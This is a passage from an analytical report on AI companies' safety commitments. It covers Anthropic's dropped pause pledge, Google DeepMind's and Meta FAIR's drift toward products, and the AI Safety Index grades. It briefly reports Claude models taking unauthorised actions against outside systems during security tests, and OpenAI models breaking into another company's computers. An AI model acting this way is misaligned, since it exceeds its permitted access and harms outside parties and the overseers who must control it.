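The trustees gained some power from the change. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto in the hardest cases, although the managers who write the report can influence how much it seems to rely on that argument. In April 2026 the trustees also gained the power to ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on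 the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that they had not asked for one and recommended that they do so next time. The trustees could not veto the withdrawal of the pledge itself, because the board only has to consult them about changes to the policy.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem, in which the best course for all companies together is too damaging for any one of them to take alone. Anthropic wrote that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but gave up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later.

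The February post adds three practical reasons. First, tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials end after stronger models are available. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, the strictest protections may be more than any single company can provide. A report by the research organisation RAND called its highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

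Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. This resembles the problem with bonuses in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because a rule that penalises honest measurement tends to produce worse measurement.

Some critics were not persuaded. *Competition*, an unsigned web summary of statements by AI leaders, quotes Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that introduced this type of policy, as saying Anthropic had moved into "triage mode". Painter feared that danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

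Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have hurt the company so much that governments and rivals would have had to take the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies a release would not, in their view, have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

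They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and it had promised to make a serious effort to match better measures that rivals introduced at a similar cost. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. This is a good defence of the new policy, but it does little to defend the old one, because many people believed that the pledge was binding and, as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic did not correct them. Presumably some of those people took jobs at Anthropic or recommended it to others because of the pledge.

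Competition does not explain why Anthropic left out some promises. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have reduced the company's lead much.

They also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for laws to solve it. Anthropic has since done more. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei joined more than 1,000 technology workers who asked Washington in July to support a coordinated slowdown, and that the legislation he proposed in November includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. But Anthropic also drafted a bill, leaked in the autumn, that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly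 better than no bill.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the same month that it withdrew the pause pledge, Anthropic kept another commitment by refusing to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts, labelled the company a supply chain risk and told contractors to stop using its models, according to the essay *Greed Is the Engine*.

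Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but the label put much more at risk, because many large companies do some work for the military. Anthropic sued, and two courts issued preliminary rulings. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance, which the First Amendment forbids. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

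Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's limits, and 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter of solidarity. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon the same week. *Competition* says the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic the same terms.

The refusal is good evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could see what it stood to lose, though it may also have benefited by pleasing employees and private customers. But the refusal concerned how a customer may use an existing model, and it did not require Anthropic to build the next one more slowly. The February policy covers a different kind of sacrifice, in which a company lets rivals get ahead.

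### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic slowed some of its development later in the year. Over the summer, Claude models took unauthorised actions against outside systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then paused training in some environments while it added live monitoring and strengthened the isolated computers it used for tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Like OpenAI's slowdown that August, this followed an embarrassing failure, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would have had commercial reasons to respond in much the same way.

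The delay Amodei announced in November is harder to explain that way. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the announcement as the second part of an argument for slower development Amodei had begun in September. According to the passage in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment, meaning that the models reliably do what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

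Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic had a lead of three months, it gave up half of it. No law required the delay, and the company had promised one in its policy only in narrow circumstances. The delay therefore counts against the view that Anthropic abandoned unilateral restraint along with the promise. But outsiders can't tell how soon the training run would otherwise have been ready to start, and a lab can choose a convenient time for a voluntary delay, whereas a binding rule might force it to delay when it is behind.

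Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei explained in September that, although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with access like an employee's could see what the company leaves out. This arrangement partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic evaluates itself, as long as the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

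### Can Anthropic still afford to pause?

Anthropic was a much smaller company in 2023, when it promised to keep its finances ready for a pause. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, May 2026) contrasts the safety lab of 2021 with the $380 billion company it had become. In November 2026, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The dispute with the Pentagon had evidently not crippled the company. Its operating loss was $567 million, about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue.

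On those figures, Anthropic could survive a pause in training for some time, because it would keep selling its existing models. But the same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs either much higher sales or investors to make up the difference. Sales growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

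Anthropic could use much of that computing power for customers or safety research while it was not training a new model, so its computing contracts do not rule out a short delay like the one in November. A long pause would be much riskier for the company, because customers would move to rivals with better models while Anthropic still had to pay for the computing power. Anthropic says it changed its policy in response to what competitors might do, but the contracts now give it a second reason to avoid the promise it made in 2023.

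### Does Anthropic overrate its own lead?

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. Zarkesh left in the summer of 2026, partly out of doubt that Anthropic's existence had made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Amodei as driven by "an immense care for the world" and does not accuse the founders of bad faith, but it argues that this sincerity is part of the problem.

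If you believe that your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes a moral duty, and any safety measure that might let a rival overtake it looks harmful. Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy changed as a result. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

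A company that is safer than its rivals can still increase the overall risk by competing. In a hypothetical case, suppose a rival working alone would have a 12% chance of causing a disaster. If Anthropic competes, the rival hurries and its risk rises to 15%, while Anthropic's is 10%. If each company is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 12.5%, slightly higher than if Anthropic had stayed out. If Anthropic had a 70% chance of finishing first, the overall risk would fall to 11.5% and competing would be right.

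The answer also depends on how accurately Anthropic estimates its rival's risk. Suppose its staff overestimate that risk by two percentage points, putting it at 14% if the rival works alone and 17% in a race. They will calculate that competing lowers the risk from 14% to 13.5%, even if they have only a 50% chance of winning, and will join a race they should have stayed out of.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's staff make this kind of mistake. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese report on the letter, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, Zarkesh thinks they tend to read OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models learned to predict text, as a competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt at cooperation. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic's staff would have to ask whether their own acceleration was doing any good. Zarkesh noticed how far this bias had shaped their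 own thinking only after leaving, because a bias is hard to see when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues all share it.

This complicates the lesson from the Bolivian banks, where a shared identity helped staff with different backgrounds work together. Amodei has said that he spends 40% of his time on the company's culture. A strong culture may well stop the safety and commercial sides of Anthropic from fighting, but it could do so by leading both to believe that whatever keeps the company ahead is also safe.

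The letter gives two examples of competition changing Anthropic's limits. The first is the weakened promise to pause. The second is zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no record of what a customer does with its models. The company had decided to end this arrangement but reversed that decision. In 2023 it had planned for either Anthropic or the customer to keep records from Level 3 models for at least 30 days to help in an emergency. Because customers have a legitimate interest in privacy, the reversal is weaker evidence than the change to the promise to pause.

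Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's progress pushes OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, that Chinese developers may learn from its models' outputs, and that its hard line on China makes international cooperation harder. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, since the other companies had reasons to hurry before Anthropic existed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, made a similar charge about the company's belief that nobody else will act responsibly.

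Mrinank Sharma's resignation is less informative. Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026, about two weeks before the new policy took effect and in the same week as the other departures Barrett covered. In a public letter, Sharma wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it was, personally and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. The letter was too general to show which decisions Sharma had in mind or whether competition caused them.

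Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real investments in safety, including the outside evaluators and the delayed training run. The delay is evidence against the idea that Anthropic will never risk its lead, but not against the milder complaint that it needs very strong reasons to do so. The embedded evaluators may not share the company's assumptions about rivals, which makes them useful judges of whether a particular model is safe. But nobody has asked them whether Anthropic should be in the race, and the company still relies on its own assessment of itself to answer that question.

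## What happens to a research lab inside a large company?

Google DeepMind and FAIR, Meta's research lab, belong to companies that can fund research out of advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors and customers to pay for theirs. For years this corporate funding produced a great deal of open science. DeepMind accounted for 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures in Sifted, and only Google and Meta had more influence.

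In May 2025 the American business channel CNBC reported that more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the companies, had described a move away from research and towards products that earn money. People who have left a company are more likely than most to dislike its direction, but other evidence supports much of what they described. Some of the changes began years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to which people usually attribute them.

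### The terms of DeepMind's sale

DeepMind could have survived without Google in 2014. According to 1843 magazine, it had plenty of cash and a plan to fund research by designing games. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted Google's money and computing power, and spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind run itself after the $600 million sale.

The most important term was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind built AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, so Google could not simply take it. A person familiar with the deal told the magazine that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. The companies did not publish its members' names. Because the agreement protected a technology that did not yet exist, it was little help in disputes over DeepMind's existing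 work.

Google's takeover of DeepMind's health division in November 2018 led to a dispute over patient data. The division had built Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran the division, had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Partner hospitals got three days' notice of the takeover. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google would not automatically be able to use patient data for other products.

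DeepMind was in a weak position to resist because it depended on Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2017 it charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, about a quarter of what it spent on staff, and lost £282 million. Sifted reports that it has made a profit since 2020, partly by selling services within Alphabet. But because Alphabet is both its owner and a major customer, that profit may reflect little more than how much Alphabet has agreed to pay.

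The founders also tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this, according to Axios, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. If DeepMind had kept losing money at its 2017 rate, it would have used up Hoffman's money in less than three years. In April 2021 it told staff that Google had ended the negotiations over greater autonomy, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

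### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

DeepMind's researchers were already complaining in 2019 that they needed layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. According to the magazine 1843, DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully to avoid frightening the public with the prospect of AGI.

The best-known dispute over a paper took place elsewhere in Google. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with several colleagues and outside researchers. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, learned prejudices from internet text, and could lead readers to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine. Its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

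Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone the reviewers had consulted. Google did not agree to the conditions and accepted what it regarded as a resignation.

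Gebru said that Google had fired her. By her account, she had asked for an explanation and offered to agree a leaving date later if the company refused to give one. Google ended her employment immediately, while she was on holiday, citing an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts.

Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned, but in both accounts managers objected to a paper's content and did not just check it for trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" that year and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. The dispute ended Gebru's employment at Google but did not keep the paper's argument from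 the public, since the paper came out in March 2021.

Frimpong cites the departures of Google's ethics researchers as a sign that competition weakens ethical oversight. But Gebru left two years before ChatGPT was released, so the race that followed cannot explain her departure. Google's desire to protect its existing business and reputation could have been enough to cause it.

### Google after ChatGPT

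ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and the company declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 on a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. The Washington Post later reported that Dean had told researchers in February to share their work only after Google had turned it into products.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography, reports that Hassabis told Mallaby at about that time, "This is wartime". The merger also had a technical justification, because training one very large model takes more chips and coordination than two separate groups could easily manage.

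DeepMind later tightened its publication rules, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the changes as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the report, adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing "the transformer papers for general use". Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, so Google had seen a rival use its published research to build a product that threatened it.

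A delay of only six months makes more sense for a lab protecting its lead than for one worried about misuse. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google had an obvious interest in hiding the first kind of result. Its reason for withholding the second is less clear. It may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or to keep attackers from using the weaknesses.

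In August 2026 Google further reduced DeepMind's separation from the rest of the company. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily work and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai says Kavukcuoglu is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. One person therefore now oversees both the research and the app that competes with it for chips.

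*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The change came while Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this delay with powerful new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has since released Gemini 4 and is again among the leading AI developers.

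Google also moved the staff who study AI's harms. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving its Responsible AI research teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built". Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, into the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests whether models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its staff objected that they would be less independent and would see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Google had given closeness to that work as the reason for the 2024 move.

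### The pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It did so after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google removed the promise in February 2025 and described its new principles as "centered on bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative partnership" (Google, 2025). That description does not rule out any particular use.

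In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and work with companies to support national security. This is a serious argument, and people with no stake in Google's sales make it too. But government contracts also bring in revenue. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, as several of its competitors did.

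This case differs from that of the publication rules because neither the pledge nor its removal had much to do with ChatGPT. Google made the pledge under pressure from its staff and dropped it when that pressure was weaker and the market for military AI was larger. Wars and a new American government had also changed the politics of military work by then, so it is unclear from the sequence of events whether Google wanted the contracts or had changed its mind about defence.

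### The decline of FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, founded FAIR in 2013 to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a researcher who left in 2021 as saying that people could pitch a project in robotics or speech recognition to their manager "and just do it".

Meta began to reorganise its AI work before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022 it moved most of its AI teams into product groups and its research lab, FAIR, into Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual- and augmented-reality products. Meta (2022) promised that the lab's mission and charter would "remain unchanged", but Goldman reports that many researchers left.

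ChatGPT at first made FAIR more important, because the lab had expertise that Meta suddenly needed. FAIR's researchers published Llama, a language model that other researchers could run themselves, in February 2023, and Llama 2 in July. But the lab had fought another Meta team for computing power, and more than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months of its publication. Meta then gave later versions to a separate product organisation, GenAI. In January 2024 it combined FAIR and GenAI into one group, a move that a former FAIR leader called a "blow".

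FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced her departure in April 2025. By then, former employees were saying that the lab received less compute than Meta's product teams. Meta declined to comment on how it divided compute, but said it remained strongly committed to FAIR. Yann LeCun, the lab's founder, called the situation "a new beginning" because a separate product group left FAIR free to concentrate on long-term work.

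The following months did not bear this out:

- In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put FAIR, the product teams and a new lab into one division devoted to superintelligence, according to the memo in Fortune (2025).
- That summer, Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, described a further split into four groups. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported that FAIR would continue its long-term research, while the new TBD Lab took charge of the large language models.
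- In October, Meta cut about 600 of the division's several thousand jobs. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that the cuts affected FAIR, product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Meta expected most of the people affected to find other jobs in the company.
- In November, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that LeCun planned to leave and found a startup, which he then did.

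LeCun left partly over a scientific disagreement. He doubted that language models would ever reason like people and preferred "world models", systems that learn how the world works from video and other data. He thought these might take a decade to mature. A company that found language models scientifically more promising could have moved money away from his approach even if it had no product to sell.

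A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 while former employees complained about FAIR's share of compute. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview, Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or more at the end of 2025 before seeing the models it would pay for. Meta was willing to take an enormous risk on research, but only when the research was into the models behind its products.

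Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song to lead its AI research in June 2026. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that Song wants agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, to be "economically valuable". This aim is much narrower than FAIR's original one, although getting agents to do useful work is also a demanding scientific test.

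Meta is now selective about which models it gives away. It let people download the weights of its Llama models, but in July 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced a newer model with an API, which lets developers send requests to a model on the company's computers without receiving its weights. That month Meta also published two articles about its vision models under the heading "Open Source". One described their use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the other, *Reimagining Independence*, described their use in robots that assist disabled people. Free vision models help scientists and improve Meta's reputation, and they give little help to companies competing with its chatbot.

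### Why Google still pays for science

DeepMind has continued to do science that Google does not sell directly. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases and look for drugs. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Hassabis, who is not a neutral judge, told staff in an August 2026 message that DeepMind's fundamental and scientific research "continues to lead the world".

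Google has reasons to pay for DeepMind's research even if it cares only about profit. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that good publicity gave DeepMind some power over Google, especially while Google faced criticism over privacy and fake news. Interesting research also attracted people whom Google did not want working at Facebook or Apple.

AlphaFold has acquired a commercial side as well. Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to find drugs. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold2 in 2021, but when it published AlphaFold3 in May 2024, it at first offered only a limited online service. After scientists protested, it released the code for non-commercial use that November. Google kept funding the research as it became more valuable, but shared the results less freely.

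DeepMind also fared better than FAIR because Google gave it the main product to build. Meta kept its research lab alongside a product group that gradually took over the most important work. DeepMind's scientists kept their standing by making Gemini, but it took up much of their time. Jumper and two other AlphaFold researchers have since left for Anthropic. They were probably not trying to escape commercial pressure, since Anthropic depends on sales even more than DeepMind does. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals paid more, Google had fallen behind, and shares in a company about to go public could make them rich.

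### What the timing can prove

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence | Google took over its health division (2018) and ended talks on autonomy (2021) | Google merged it with Google Brain (2023) and did not replace its chief executive (2026) |
| Google's publication rules | Slow approval at DeepMind (2019), "sensitive topics" review (2020) | Products before papers (2023), six-month wait (reported in 2025) |
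| FAIR's position | Meta moved it into Reality Labs (June 2022) | Meta combined it with a product group (2024) and cut jobs (2025) |

Both companies were tightening control before November 2022, so ChatGPT did not start the process. The later changes were larger and came faster, which suggests that ChatGPT accelerated it. But other things happened at the same time. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, because its revenue was lower than expected. Models also became more capable, which strengthened the safety case for publishing less about them.

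Comparing fields within one lab would be more informative than comparing dates. In an invented example, a lab's papers on generative AI fall from 100 a year to 60 after ChatGPT, while its biology papers fall from 50 to 45. If general cost-cutting reduced both fields by 10%, it would account for 10 of the 40 lost generative AI papers, and competition might explain the other 30. But if the lab moved biologists to its chatbot, competition would have reduced the biology papers too, and the estimate of 30 would be too low.

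The reported rules at DeepMind pass a rough version of this test, because the six-month wait applied to strategic papers on generative AI and not to all research. Together, the rules and Dean's instruction to put products first are better evidence of a commercial motive than the date the rules appeared.

### Protection or delay?

A rich parent company protects a lab from having to earn money quickly. When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos whether he felt pressure to put advertisements in Google's AI products, he replied that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was testing advertisements at the time.

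Even a profitable parent company has limited chips and researchers, and when it faces a strong rival, it wants to use both on its products. Its profits can add to this pressure, because the rival threatens them. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had neglected AI coding tools in 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Bell Labs didn't have this problem because AT&T had a monopoly.

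Former FAIR researchers disagree about whether open-ended work will return. William Falcon, who now runs Lightning AI, called the lab's best years a "honeymoon period" and said a return to products was natural. Another said companies cycle between exploiting what they know and needing new ideas, which is why they keep a research team. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, thought companies that want fundamental research should give universities money with no conditions.

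When Dean left Google in August 2026 to start an independent public benefit corporation for discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, Google became a founding investor in the company and its cloud computing partner. Dean's researchers will not have to compete with Gemini's managers for a place in Google's plans, but they will again have to satisfy investors.

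## Have safety commitments weakened across the industry?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set limits on the severe risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Two years later, a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. Yet their safety frameworks had become more detailed and covered more dangers.

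### Three sets of grades

The panel worked on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey. Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

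The institute sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, not against other companies, and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

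The table compares the results with those of the *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
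| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

These grades do not show a steady decline. The average for the seven companies graded in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47, mostly because of xAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03 points, and one passage of the 2026 edition still gives it a C+.

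The method also changed with each edition. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 to 37, and the number of reviewers went from six to eight to seven. Only four reviewers graded companies in all three editions. In 2026 the institute added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Lobbying counted towards governance in July 2025 but towards information sharing from December.

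Such changes could greatly affect a company's score. DeepSeek's, for example, almost tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half, though its safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much. In December the reviewers had given Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law required, such as labelling AI-generated content.

Answering the survey also affects a company's grades, because it is one of the indicators. Meta answered in 2026 but not in December 2025, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. xAI did the reverse, and its grade fell from C to D. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, so the survey does not explain all of its improvement. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

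Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights. These views may lower the grades, but they are a poor explanation for changes between editions, since the institute was campaigning throughout.

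The index grades only five of the 12 developers that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as having published a safety framework. It leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, among others.

### Better documents, weaker promises

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after it withdrew its promise to pause, yet one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade can rise while a framework's most important promise weakens because it covers the whole framework, including how a company identifies risks and who is responsible for them. Anthropic had also added a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

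Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models. But the reviewers concluded that it had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause, and they could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Meta added rules on losing control of a model but weakened its commitment to pause. xAI's framework allows the company to release a model despite a risk identified in its tests if the benefits of release outweigh that risk.

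Four of the nine companies had no framework to weaken. One of them, Z.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish one but had not done so by June 2026, when the institute finished collecting evidence.

Companies' safety practices have both strengthened and weakened. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. Such trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. By December Anthropic had left them out of its latest round of tests, and in July 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review. Anthropic has pointed out that these trials are slow, so the pace of development may explain their absence better than a loss of interest in safety.

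Anthropic also weakened its privacy protections. The institute had praised it in July 2025 for not training on users' data, but by December it was training on that data by default. On the other hand, Anthropic had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2026, while a year earlier only OpenAI had done so.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Some companies now reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is careless. Anthropic added such an exception to its rules in October 2024, and OpenAI announced its own in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

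The clause applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
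- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to show this.

These conditions do limit OpenAI. Under the second, it can't use the clause in secret without breaking its own rules. But the framework also lets rivals' conduct count in a less visible way. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement.

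Developers have a reasonable case for taking rivals into account. If criminals can get the same help from another company's model, strict rules at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and prevent little crime. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that fixed limits could hold back a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

The argument is much weaker for models that cause harm on their own. A rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's models any less likely to break into another company's computers, as they did in July 2026, so a second careless company adds a new danger.

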